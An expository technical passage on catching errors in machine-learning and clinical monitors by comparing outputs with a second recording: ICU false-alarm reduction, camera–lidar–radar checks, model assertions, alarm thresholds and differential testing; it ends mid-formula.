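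These figures pool the alarms that the investigators used to tune the rules with those they held back for testing. Unusually, the program did better on the held-back alarms, rejecting 63.2% of the false alarms and 4.0% of the true ventricular tachycardias. Aboukhalil and colleagues also reported the pooled figures because they suspected the test recordings were of better quality.

They also report that the program reduced the false alarm rate from 42.7% to 17.2%. The 17.2% is a share of the original 5,386 alarms. Of the alarms that would still have sounded, about 24% would have been false, and this is the rate a nurse would notice.

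A check can look much better on a small sample than it is. In an earlier study by the same group, which had 89 alarms from 21 patients, comparison with the pressure trace identified every false alarm and rejected no true ones. The later study had sixty times as many alarms, and the comparison missed two fifths of the false ones.

The check acts only after the monitor has sounded, so it cannot find an arrhythmia that the monitor missed. The investigators thought their recordings probably contained 200 to 300 such events. To find them, a program would have to compare the two traces continuously, which would give it far more chances to raise false alarms of its own. The method also needs a sensor in an artery, and only 63.8% of the patients in the database had one at any point in their stay.

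Some of this gain may not have required a second kind of recording. The hospital had set its monitors to analyse a single lead (one electrical view of the heart), although they could analyse several. Most false asystole alarms occurred because the heartbeats in that lead were too small to count as valid beats under the standard for heart monitors. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* reports that human reviewers could use seven leads of the electrocardiogram to judge 94% of 12,671 arrhythmia alarms, and rarely needed any other trace.

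Better software can also reduce false alarms. According to *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*, a manufacturer's 2012 algorithm gave 66% fewer false alarms than its 2003 algorithm on the same recordings. That comparison left out 24 patients whose pacemaker settings or heart conditions had caused 81.3% of the false alarms, so the reduction applies only to the remaining minority of false alarms. Even so, anyone who plans to add a sensor should first find out how well the existing one could perform with all its leads and the right settings. More leads will expose a single loose electrode, but they help less when the patient's movement disturbs all the electrodes together.

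### The 2015 PhysioNet challenge

PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, held a competition on this problem. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, assembled 1,250 alarms from four hospitals and three makers of monitors. As in the earlier study, the monitors' own conventional algorithms had generated the alarms. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and a two-thirds majority had to agree on whether it was true. Entrants received 750 alarms, and the organisers kept the other 500 hidden for scoring. Each record contained two electrocardiogram leads and at least one pulse trace, either arterial pressure or a photoplethysmogram, which uses light to follow the volume of blood in the skin.

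The score treats the loss of a true alarm as five times as bad as the acceptance of a false one:

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN).

TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the number of false alarms rejected, FP the number of false alarms kept and FN the number of true alarms rejected. The hidden set had 157 true alarms and 343 false ones, so a program that accepted every alarm would score 31.4, and one that rejected every alarm would score 30.4.

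*False alarm reduction in critical care* (Clifford, Kella and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the results from 38 teams. The winner of the real-time event kept 92% of the true alarms, rejected 88% of the false ones and scored 81.39. In a second event, where programs could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm, the winner kept 99% of the true alarms, rejected 80% of the false ones and scored 85.04. The extra 30 seconds prevented most of the losses of true alarms, but a patient whose heart has stopped cannot wait that long. The American standard for heart monitors requires an alarm for a stopped heart within ten seconds.

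No team came first for every type of alarm. Among the methods published after the challenge, the best scores were 100 for extreme tachycardia, 97.4 for asystole, 93.8 for extreme bradycardia, 88.7 for ventricular fibrillation and 76.7 for ventricular tachycardia.

### Why ventricular tachycardia is the hard case

A pulse contradicts an asystole alarm because a stopped heart cannot produce a pulse. If the electrocardiogram shows no beats and the arterial pressure trace shows regular pulses, one of the recordings must be wrong or misread. But a patient can have ventricular tachycardia and a regular pulse at the same time, with both recordings correct. The diagnosis of ventricular tachycardia depends on where the beats start, which the electrocardiogram reveals through the shape of each beat. The pressure trace shows how often blood arrives and with what force, but not which part of the heart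 set off the contraction.

A very high heart rate helps, but Clifford and colleagues point out that the other signals look more normal at lower rates. The alarm needs only five beats at 100 a minute, a rate many people reach by climbing stairs. Such a run can end in about three seconds and barely change a pressure trace.

Aboukhalil and colleagues tried to allow for this by rejecting an alarm only if the pulse stayed below 80 beats a minute throughout, but they still rejected 9.4% of the true alarms. A plausible reason is that a heart that beats early has had little time to fill, so its pulse may be too weak for the program to count. The electrocardiogram would then show a fast run while the artery showed a slow pulse, even with both sensors working properly.

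Unfortunately, a good check would be very useful for this alarm. Harvey (2023) explains in *A new algorithm for an old problem* that a patient's movement can look like ventricular tachycardia on the electrocardiogram and lead to unnecessary drugs, catheter examinations and even implanted devices. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2026) describes false alarms as a persistent problem in detecting this rhythm.

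In the 2008 study, the pressure check silenced one true ventricular tachycardia alarm for every three false ones. The investigators suggested turning the check off for this alarm, so that false alarms would fall to 22.7% of the original total instead of 17.2%. That seems the right decision. When two recordings can both be correct and still differ, a lower tolerance or a cleaner signal will not solve the problem, because the reference does not measure the property in dispute.

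### Cameras, lidar and radar

A car may also carry several kinds of sensor that record the same road. Lidar can pick up echoes from dust, spray or reflections, and a detector may mistake a cluster of them for an obstacle. A camera records ordinary light and is unlikely to show a solid object in the same place. To check the detection, a program uses the known positions of the two sensors to project the box around the lidar points into the camera image, then looks for an object there. A rule like this is one of the examples given for model assertions, a framework for writing such checks in code.

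An object's absence from the camera image is evidence against a lidar detection only if the camera could have recorded the object. At night or against a low sun, the lidar may clearly detect an unlit trailer that is invisible in the image. If the program then deletes the lidar detection, it makes the same mistake as the pressure check that silences a true alarm, and the car may not brake. A good model is the intensive care rule that the original detection stands when the reference is of poor quality. Carmakers disagree about whether a car should have sensors whose readings can conflict, but the designers of any car that has them must decide which detections to delete.

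Comparing the image with the point cloud can also reveal a timing fault that neither recording shows by itself. Suppose the camera's clock runs 50 milliseconds late and a car 20 metres away crosses the road at 10 metres per second. The car moves half a metre in that time, so if the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, the lidar points will land 25 pixels away from the car's image. Each sensor has recorded the car correctly, and a detector using either one alone may work perfectly, but a program that merges the two may get the car's position wrong or report two cars.

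A program can look for such a fault by shifting one recording in time by various amounts to find the best match between the lidar points and the outlines in the image. If the best shift is not zero, the clocks probably disagree. A camera knocked out of position also spoils the match, but it displaces everything, even when nothing moves. A timing fault displaces only what moves relative to the sensors, and by more at higher speeds, so the program cannot detect one while the car is parked in an empty street. The match also gives only the difference between the clocks, so finding out which one is wrong requires a third clock.

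Some delays are natural and must be corrected before any comparison. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels two metres during one scan of a lidar that turns ten times a second. The pulse reaches an artery slightly after the heart's electrical signal occurs. One team in the PhysioNet challenge estimated this delay for the pulse traces, then matched beats within a window of 150 milliseconds.

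A second sensor of the same kind adds much less. In *Failing to Learn* (2018), Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues looked for objects that a camera-based detector had missed. They compared its output on the left and right images of a stereo pair, and on successive frames of a video. If the detector found a car in one image but not in the corresponding place in the other, they treated this as a possible miss, then used a trained classifier to identify the real ones. This can catch misses of objects that the detector only just recognises, or a fault in one camera. But darkness and fog affect both cameras, and a vehicle that the detector has never learned to recognise looks much the same from a slightly different position. Because the same detector processes both images, the method is closer to a metamorphic test than to a comparison with a separate reference.

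#### Predicting the radar echo

A program can also work backwards from the detector's output to the recording. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) starts with a neural network that estimates a car's position, size and heading from one radar measurement. Just before a crash, the heading matters because it affects where the other car will strike. The method has four steps.

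1. From the reported position and heading, the program works out which sides of the car face the radar.
2. It divides the edges of the car into cells of 10 by 10 centimetres and calculates how many echoes each cell should return and how strong they should be. Wheels get extra echoes because their parts move at different speeds.
3. It compares this prediction with the real echoes using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to turn into the other.
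4. It repeats the comparison with the car turned by each whole number of degrees from −10 to +10, and replaces the network's heading with the one that fits best.

On 1,192 test measurements, this reduced the average heading error from 3.50 to 2.84 degrees. The share of headings wrong by 5 degrees or more fell from 23.7% to 15.9%.

The network and the physical model both use the same radar echoes, so comparing them is not a check against a second kind of recording. If a reflection from a wall distorts the echoes, both are affected. The physical model belongs with the simple formulas of the previous section, and it can reveal when the network has misread an accurate recording. The evidence is also narrow. The team used one test car, indoors, with a stationary radar, and set some of the model's constants from the same measurements used to train the network.

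The method corrects headings and would need changes before it could raise alarms. It rescales the score within each measurement, so the score ranks the 21 headings but does not show whether the best one fits well. When Engert and colleagues started it from the true heading on 7,324 measurements, it still changed the heading by 3.35 degrees on average, which is about as large as the network's own average error on the test set. An alarm with a tolerance of 2 or 3 degrees would therefore often sound when the network was right.

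#### The cost of another sensor

Checks that use only the existing recording are popular partly because they are cheap. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) note in *TRIM* that extra sensors just for monitoring are not always cost-effective in production vehicles. Their monitor uses values from inside a lidar detector's neural network over four successive frames to estimate whether the detector has missed a road user in the area ahead of the car. Given one frame with a miss and one without, their best version ranked the frame with the miss as more suspect 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

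That is a real but weak signal. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor would also have to flag 76% of the frames without one. Like any check on a single recording, it is also limited by what the sensor picked up. A pedestrian who returned no laser echoes leaves no direct trace in the network's internal numbers. If the car already has a camera or radar for other reasons, using it as a reference requires little more than some computing time.

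### Checking or fusing

Someone with two recordings can either keep the second out of the predictor and use it to check the output, or feed both into the predictor to get a better answer. Feeding in both is called fusion, and it means the second recording can no longer serve as an independent check on the output.

Suppose a clot in the catheter flattens a patient's pressure trace while the heart beats normally. A predictor that uses only the electrocardiogram will indicate a normal rhythm. The reference, which uses the pressure trace, will show no pulse, so the check will raise an alarm and a nurse can find the clot. If the predictor uses both traces and has learned to give weight to the pressure, it may indicate that the heart has stopped. The check will then raise no alarm, because the same sensor fault has made the predictor and the reference wrong in the same way.

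Fusion is tempting because it usually works better on average, as entries to the PhysioNet challenge show. *Reduction of False Critical ECG Alarms using Waveform Features* (Zong, 2015) describes a program that judged each alarm from the pulse traces alone, with the two electrocardiogram leads then added as an option. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues, 2019) describes a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, that used measurements from all the signals. The table gives their real-time results on the hidden alarms.

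| Program | Signals used | True alarms kept | False alarms rejected | Score | Score for ventricular tachycardia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong | pulse traces | 92% | 58% | 62.96 | 45.31 |
| Zong | pulse traces and electrocardiogram | 90% | 70% | 68.21 | 51.18 |
| Au-Yeung and colleagues | pulse traces and electrocardiogram | 92% | 87% | 79.89 | 78.67 |

In Zong's program, any one signal can veto an alarm. An extra signal can therefore only add rejections, which explains why the program rejected more false alarms and also lost more true ones. The random forest can weigh the signals against each other. Its advantage is greatest for ventricular tachycardia, where the shape of the beats in the electrocardiogram matters most and the pulse says least. (The forest's team later reported 83.08, but only after its results on the hidden alarms had prompted a new rule for slow heart rates, so that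 figure is no longer a clean test.)

The random forest still rejected 8% of the true alarms, and because it had already used every signal in the record, none was left to reveal those mistakes independently. Zong's first version scores much lower, but it checks each alarm without using the electrocardiogram that raised it. The scores measure only how well each program classifies alarms, so they don't reflect the benefit of keeping a recording in reserve.

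#### Fusing with a sensor that does not record the heart

In *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, Boulanger (2026) combines a wearable electrocardiogram with an accelerometer, which measures body movement, to discount apparent arrhythmias that occur while the wearer is moving. A separate neural network processes each signal. A small additional network then gives each signal a weight between 0 and 1, depending on the recording. The average weight was 0.71 for the electrocardiogram and 0.41 for the accelerometer.

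This system is designed to combine the accelerometer with the electrocardiogram, and the accelerometer could not have served as a reference anyway. It records movement rather than the heart, so it gives no estimate of the rhythm to compare with the predictor's. At most, it can show when the electrocardiogram is less reliable. But real arrhythmias also occur during exercise, and a system that has learned to discount the electrocardiogram during movement may treat them as noise.

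The training data make the second signal even less independent. The heart recordings came from a standard collection that has no accelerometer data, so Boulanger added noise to them and generated artificial movement to match. The amount of noise determined the strength of the movement, from about 0.0016 metres per second squared for the mildest noise used in training to 0.1 for the strongest. In effect, the network received a measure of the added noise. A real accelerometer is less informative about noise, since an arm can move without disturbing the electrodes, and an electrode can come loose while the wearer sits still.

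The system classified 99.5% of heartbeats correctly on clean signals and 88.2% under the heaviest noise, but these tests also used the artificial movement. Boulanger also tried the system on real accelerometer recordings from 20 healthy volunteers. All had normal heart rhythms, so that trial could show false alarms but not whether the system misses an arrhythmia in someone who is running.

#### Keeping a separate recording

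Whether to fuse the second recording with the first or withhold it from the predictor depends on what the output is for. A car's braking system that must respond within a tenth of a second needs the best single estimate, which usually comes from fusing the recordings. If the aim is to find where a predictor fails, a withheld recording is more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

With three recordings, a team can feed two into the predictor and keep the third as the reference. A hospital could use the electrocardiogram and the light sensor on the finger as inputs and check the predictor against the arterial pressure. With only two recordings, a team can still note where the single-sensor detectors disagree before merging their answers, as the racing teams could, but the merged answer then has no independent check.

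Rerunning a fused predictor with one input removed is less useful. A large change in the answer shows that the predictor relies on that input, but the same network produces both answers and may make the same mistake twice.

In a large system, it may be unclear whether a recording is still separate from the predictor's inputs, because one team may add an input that another team uses for checking. A simple test is to replace the reserved recording with one from a different patient or road and run the predictor again. If the output changes at all, the predictor is using the recording, which can no longer serve as an independent reference.

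## Writing the comparison and setting the alarm threshold

A camera detector reports rectangles in an image, in pixels, while a lidar detector reports boxes on the road, in metres, so their outputs can't be compared directly. The comparison code has to convert both outputs to the same kind of quantity, match detections of the same object and measure how far apart they are. Bugs in this code also cause alarms, which a reviewer can easily blame on the predictor.

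### From two outputs to one discrepancy

The comparison needs a quantity that both outputs can supply, such as the distance to the car ahead or the number of heartbeats per minute. The units and definitions must both match. If lidar clustering gives the distance to a car's rear bumper and the camera detector gives the distance to its centre, the two differ by more than two metres on an ordinary saloon car even when both are exactly right. Totals may still be comparable when individual cases are not. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes practitioners who know roughly how often their model should predict an outcome. They treat a sudden jump, for example to 20%, as a sign of trouble in either the model or the population. This kind of check misses errors that cancel out in the total.

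Next, the code has to align the outputs in time. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, compared the camera, lidar and radar detectors of Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator. They paired the outputs that were closest in time, which is simple but leaves a time gap. On the test vehicle in *CARE* (2026), the newest camera frame was 0.11 to 0.14 seconds old on average when the program made a decision about the lidar, and 0.42 seconds old at the 95th percentile. A car approaching at 20 metres per second travels 2 to 3 metres in the average gap and more than 8 metres in the longer one. When Antonante and colleagues compared detections from successive moments, they first used each obstacle's estimated speed to update its position. If they had no speed for an obstacle, they assumed the average for its type and adjusted the tolerance for the uncertainty.

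Aligning the two outputs in space means putting them into one coordinate system. An error of one degree in a sensor's direction shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. Rotation and position therefore need separate limits. *RLCNet* (2025), a learned method for calibrating lidar, radar and cameras, averages successive estimates of the sensors' alignment and adds a new estimate only if it passes one test for rotation and another for position. The code also has to discard everything that only one sensor could have recorded. Antonante and colleagues kept only obstacles that lay in both fields of view and within 5 metres of a drivable lane. Their car had no rear camera, so without this rule any car following behind would have set off an alarm.

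Then the code matches the items in the two lists. Suppose the camera detector puts two cars at 20 and 23 metres, and the lidar detector puts them at 22 and 25. A program that pairs the closest items first will match 23 with 22, which leaves 20 and 25 as a pair 5 metres apart. An assignment algorithm instead minimises the total distance, so it matches 20 with 22 and 23 with 25, and each pair is 2 metres apart. With a tolerance of 2.5 metres, only the first method raises a false alarm.

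After matching, the code can compute a discrepancy. Antonante and colleagues used three tests, which fail if the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles, if a matched pair is 2.5 metres or more apart, or if a matched pair has different classes, such as car and pedestrian. The count alone is a weak test because the numbers are equal if a detector misses one car and reports one that isn't there. The position test will usually catch this error, since the algorithm has to pair the missed car with the false one.

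The last two decisions are how large a discrepancy to tolerate and when the reference should abstain (give no verdict). A simulation by Antonante and colleagues shows why an abstention must not look like agreement. A deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera detector did not, so the check raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But as the car drew nearer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar detectors both missed it, so all the tests passed and the alarm stopped while the deer was still in the road. A third result, "unable to compare", would have shown that the radar could no longer check that part of the road. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the program could also take into account that an obstacle has probably not vanished when it leaves one sensor's view.

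### Model assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) gives such code a common form, the model assertion. A model assertion is a function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score. A higher score means a worse suspected error, and zero means the function abstains. The name comes from conventional programming, where an assertion is a line of code that checks, as the program runs, whether a condition holds.

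Their function for comparing lidar with a camera works as follows.

1. Project the three-dimensional lidar boxes into the camera image.
2. Set a counter to zero.
3. For each lidar box, look for a camera box that overlaps it. If there is none, add one to the counter.
4. Return the counter as the severity score.

The function is 11 lines long, or 28 with its helper functions. One helper defines what counts as an overlap, so it contains the tolerance. As in perception simplex, the comparison runs in only one direction, here from lidar to camera. The score doesn't depend on what the objects are, so three missed parked cars score higher (3) than one missed pedestrian in front of the car (1). Zero stands for both agreement and abstention, so if the lidar stops working and returns an empty list, the score is zero, as if the two detectors agreed.

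Kang and colleagues tried this function on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They drew 50 of its alarms at random and found a real model error in 49 of them (98%). Across the six assertions they tested on various tasks, precision ranged from 88% to 100%. With a sample of only 50, finding 49 real errors is compatible with a true precision of about 89%. The camera detector also scored only 10.6 out of 100 on the standard accuracy measure for detectors, and it made so many errors that almost any disagreement would point to one.

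A check with high precision can still have low recall. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues bought human labels for vehicles in a street video and found that 32 of the 469 labels were wrong. An assertion that an object should keep the same label from frame to frame caught 4 of the 32.

They also used the assertions to improve the models. On the street video, choosing frames to label partly by severity score reached a set accuracy with 40% fewer labels than choosing them at random or by low confidence. In a second experiment, they trained the models on automatic corrections, with no new human labels. The street video detector's score rose from 34.4 to 49.9, and a heart rhythm classifier's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.1%. Those corrections came from rules about how one model's output may change over time. For the nuScenes camera detector, the corrections came from the lidar detector's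 boxes, and the score rose from 10.6 to 14.1. However, a camera detector trained on the lidar detector's output may also learn its mistakes, and later comparisons between the two would then miss them.

Two years later, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, reported that it was hard to set severity scores by hand so that a higher score meant an error was more likely. Their system, Fixy, learns from existing labelled data how often different values occur for features such as a truck's volume or a car's speed. It scores a detected object by averaging the logarithms of these likelihoods. In their example, a detector finds a truck in two successive frames. The two volumes have likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and the speed has a likelihood of 0.21, so the score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17.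 The score has no meaning by itself, but the program can use it to rank objects for review.

Fixy mainly checked human labels against a learned lidar detector. If the detector found a plausible object over several frames and no human had drawn a box there, the annotators had probably missed it. On a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, 69% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates in a scene were objects the annotators had missed. The older assertions reached 32% when their candidates were in random order and 39% when they were ranked by the detector's confidence. The gap was smaller on the team's own data, at 76% for Fixy and 71% for confidence ranking. In one 15-second scene that the team audited completely, Fixy found 18 of the 24 missing objects.

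A scoring system trained on ordinary traffic will give a low likelihood to anything rare, so an overturned truck may look like a detector's mistake. People still have to choose the rule for matching boxes. Fixy's default matches two boxes if their overlap is more than half of the total area they cover. Two boxes 60 centimetres square around the same pedestrian fail this test if they are offset by 30 centimetres, whereas boxes around a 4.5-metre car pass easily with the same offset.

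### Setting the tolerance for a distance

For a numerical output, the tolerance follows from how much the two estimates normally vary. Suppose the predictor's error in measuring the distance to a car has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the reference's has one of 1.2 metres. Both errors average zero, follow a normal distribution and are independent. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of

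√(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 metres.

Most of this comes from the reference. Even a perfect predictor would reduce it only to 1.2 metres.

A common choice is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations, here 3.9 metres. In normal operation, the difference exceeds this about 0.27% of the time. If the predictor is wrong by exactly 3 metres, the difference exceeds 3.9 metres only when the reference's own error widens it by at least 0.9 metres, which happens about 23% of the time. If the predictor is wrong by 6 metres, the check raises an alarm unless the reference's error reduces the difference by more than 2.1 metres, so it catches about 96% of such errors.

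| Tolerance | Normal comparisons that raise an alarm | False alarms per hour at ten comparisons a second | 3 m errors caught | 6 m errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 m | 4.6% | 1,640 | 63% | 99.8% |
| 3.9 m | 0.27% | 97 | 23% | 96% |
| 5.2 m | 0.006% | 2.3 | 3% | 75% |

No tolerance in the table works well for finding 3-metre errors. One narrow enough to catch most of them causes a false alarm every two or three seconds, and one wide enough to keep false alarms tolerable misses almost all of them. A coarse reference can therefore find only gross errors. If the reference had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres instead of 1.2, three standard deviations of the difference would be about 1.75 metres, and the check would catch practically every 3-metre error at the same false alarm rate.

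A team can estimate the spread without labels, using only the differences between the two outputs. Some of the recorded differences will be real errors, which inflate the standard deviation, so it is safer to estimate the spread from the middle of the distribution, such as the range that contains the central half. If the median difference is not zero, the two outputs probably have different definitions or a calibration fault, which the team should correct first. The percentages in the last row depend most on the assumption of a normal distribution. Real sensors produce large errors more often than they would under that assumption, so a team that wants two false alarms an hour should count how often normal recordings exceed the tolerance instead of relying on the formula.

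### Yes-or-no outputs when errors are rare

A check on a yes-or-no output, such as "arrhythmia" or "no arrhythmia", has no tolerance to adjust because the two answers either match or differ. Its false alarms depend only on how often the predictor and the reference are wrong. For example, if the predictor is wrong on 2% of 100,000 cases, the reference is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent, the check will raise about 9,800 false alarms and catch about 1,800 of the predictor's 2,000 errors.

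- The predictor makes 2,000 errors. The reference is right on 90% of those cases, which gives 1,800 real alarms.
- The predictor is right on 98,000 cases. The reference is wrong on 10% of those, which gives 9,800 false alarms.

Of the 11,600 alarms, 1,800 are real, so the check's precision is 15.5%. Its recall is 90%, but would be lower if the two systems shared errors. Reviewing every alarm at three minutes each would take 580 hours. Finding as many errors in a random sample would take 4,500 hours, because reviewers would have to examine about 90,000 cases. However, reviewers who find nothing wrong in five out of six alarms may stop looking carefully.

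Precision falls as the predictor improves. If the predictor were wrong on 0.5% of cases, there would be 450 real alarms and 9,950 false ones, a precision of 4.3%. If it were wrong half the time, the same reference would give a precision of 90%. So a figure like the 98% that Kang and colleagues measured with a weak camera detector is little guide to how the same function would perform on a good detector. For half of the alarms to be real, the reference has to be as accurate as the predictor, and a simple model rarely is.

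### Reducing false alarms and what it costs

Hospitals have long adjusted their alarms, although most of these alarms compare one reading with a fixed limit rather than with a second estimate. In *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015) used 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients on general wards to calculate how often a monitor would sound for low blood oxygen with different limits and delays. The delay is how long the reading has to stay below the limit before the alarm sounds. The table gives some of their results, in alarms per patient per day.

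| Delay | Limit 83% | Limit 85% | Limit 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| 30 seconds | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 40 seconds | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 |

With the limit at 85% and the delay at 20 seconds, doubling the delay removes 44% of the alarms, and lowering the limit by two points removes 60%. Welch and colleagues, who worked for the monitor's manufacturer, did not examine whether the removed alarms had needed a response, so the table shows how many fewer alarms nurses would hear but not the possible harm to patients. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* has the same gap. It estimates that lowering the limit from 90% to 88% and adding 10 seconds to the delay might remove 55% of low-oxygen alarms, but it calls such figures hypothetical maximums and the safety of the changes debatable.

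#### Abstention

Widening the tolerance weakens the check on every case, whereas letting the reference abstain weakens it only where the reference is unreliable. In the example with 100,000 cases, suppose a quality test picks out 20,000 cases that contain 8,000 of the reference's 10,000 errors. If the reference abstains on these, it is wrong on 2.5% of the remaining 80,000. The predictor makes 1,600 errors on those 80,000 cases, and the check catches 1,560 of them, with 1,960 false alarms. Precision rises from 15.5% to 44%, and recall falls from 90% to 78%.

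That is a good tradeoff, but it assumes that the predictor errs no more often in the 20,000 cases where the reference abstains than elsewhere. Inputs that are hard for the reference are often hard for the predictor too. If half of the predictor's errors fall in those cases, recall drops to 49%. A team should record how often the reference abstains and send a sample of those cases to reviewers, since the check does not cover them.

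#### Persistence

Many false alarms are brief. In the ward recordings, 71% of the alarms for fast breathing would have lasted 30 seconds or less. *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit* (Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow, 2009) reported about six alarms an hour in each room, and staff acted on only 23% of them within five minutes, according to Pierson's summary in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*. If a change had to last 19 seconds before the alarm sounded, 67% of the ignored and ineffective alarms would disappear.

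A consistency check can likewise require a disagreement to last several frames. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that earlier monitors for lidar detectors judged each frame in isolation. In the distance example, suppose the errors in successive frames are independent and the check requires two alarms in a row. About one in 137,000 pairs of normal frames would then trigger it. But the chance of detecting a 3-metre error would fall from 23% for a single frame to 5% for a pair.

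Averaging makes better use of the same frames. The average difference over four independent frames varies half as much as a single frame's difference, so the tolerance can fall from 3.9 to 1.95 metres without raising the false alarm rate. If the predictor's 3-metre error lasts for all four frames, the check catches it 96% of the time instead of 23%. But a cloud of dust or a crooked camera causes much the same error in every frame, and neither repetition nor averaging removes it. In driving simulations by Antonante and colleagues, combining tests from two successive moments raised the best precision in identifying faulty outputs from about 90% to 97%.

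Requiring a disagreement to persist delays the alarm, and the acceptable delay depends on the fault. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stationary one. The tracking program drops the obstacle after the detector has missed it in 9 frames in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. A check that waited for 10 frames would leave only 4 to act. Cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, so a check for it can wait, but a check for a stopped heart cannot wait that long. Requiring persistence also filters out real events that are short. For example, Fixy found a motorcycle that was visible for less than a second because other vehicles hid it the rest of the time. It was close to the car, and both the annotators and an internal audit had missed it.

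The delay can depend on the size of the disagreement. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes a setting on Philips monitors that bases the delay on how far and for how long the reading has been beyond the limit. A driving check could similarly brake immediately for a 10-metre disagreement but wait half a second to confirm a 4-metre one.

Another adjustment, the deadband used in industrial control systems, reduces repeated alarms without delaying the first. The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes it as a margin by which a signal must drop below the limit before the alarm clears. If the distance check sounds at 3.9 metres and clears only below 3 metres, a difference that wavers between 3.8 and 4 metres produces one alarm instead of a new one each time it rises past 3.9.

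#### A threshold for each operating condition

A single tolerance is usually too wide in some conditions and too narrow in others. Suppose the reference's standard deviation is 1.2 metres for a car 30 metres away and grows in proportion to distance. At 10 metres, the standard deviation is 0.4 metres, so a tolerance of 1.9 metres would give the usual false alarm rate and catch nearly every 3-metre error. The fixed tolerance of 3.9 metres catches about 1% of these errors, at the distance where they matter most. At 60 metres, the standard deviation is 2.4 metres, and the fixed tolerance raises a false alarm in 11% of normal comparisons.

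Real detectors vary just as much. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Distance | Found by camera only | Found by lidar only | Found by neither | Share of the camera's misses that lidar found |
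|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 24% |

Both detectors missed most objects beyond 50 metres, so their agreement that the road is clear is poor evidence at that range, and a check should abstain instead of reporting a pass. Object type also matters. For 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, only the camera detector found the object. If the camera reports a cone and the lidar does not, the lidar has quite possibly missed it, whereas a truck reported only by the camera is more suspect. The lidar's advantage over the camera was also larger behind the car than in front, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rear camera's wider lens.

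These figures can guide abstention, but they do not give a false alarm rate, because Cao and colleagues counted missed objects, not false detections. The figures also do not cover weather or darkness. Some of the conditions are unknown while the car is driving, such as the class of an object that no detector has found. Cao and colleagues based their own map of each sensor's reliability only on distance, direction and lidar point density, which are all available before detection.

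In hospitals, the relevant condition may be the individual patient. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* found that 10% of patients produced more than half of the low-oxygen alarms at every setting tested, so adjusting the limit for those patients could remove many alarms without changing anyone else's limit. A limit chosen at one hospital may also perform differently at another. Welch and colleagues tested their chosen limits on 36 patients at a new hospital and got 10.6 alarms per patient per day, close to the 10.3 they had predicted. But the totals matched largely by coincidence, because the new hospital had four times as many blood pressure alarms as predicted and less than a third as many heart rate alarms. They attributed these differences to more patients having blood pressure monitoring and to improvements in the sensor software.

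Each extra condition also splits the data into smaller sets. At the normal false alarm rate of 0.27%, 1,000 comparisons made in fog would contain only two or three differences beyond the limit, too few to show whether the threshold for fog is right.

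## Searching for disagreements and deciding which side is wrong

Two good systems seldom disagree on ordinary inputs, so a team that waits for disagreements may wait a long time. In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) compared two handwritten-digit classifiers that misread 0.74% and 0.50% of 10,000 test images. The classifiers gave different answers on only 82 of the images.

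In differential testing, software testers run several systems on the same inputs and compare the results. They have long used it on compilers and PDF viewers. With neural networks, they can also search for disagreements by starting from an ordinary input and changing it until the networks give different answers.

### DeepXplore's search

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, built an early search of this kind. It starts from an unlabelled input, the seed, that all the networks put in the same class c. The program picks one network at random and changes the input so that this network becomes less confident of c while the others stay confident. It does this by increasing

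Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c],

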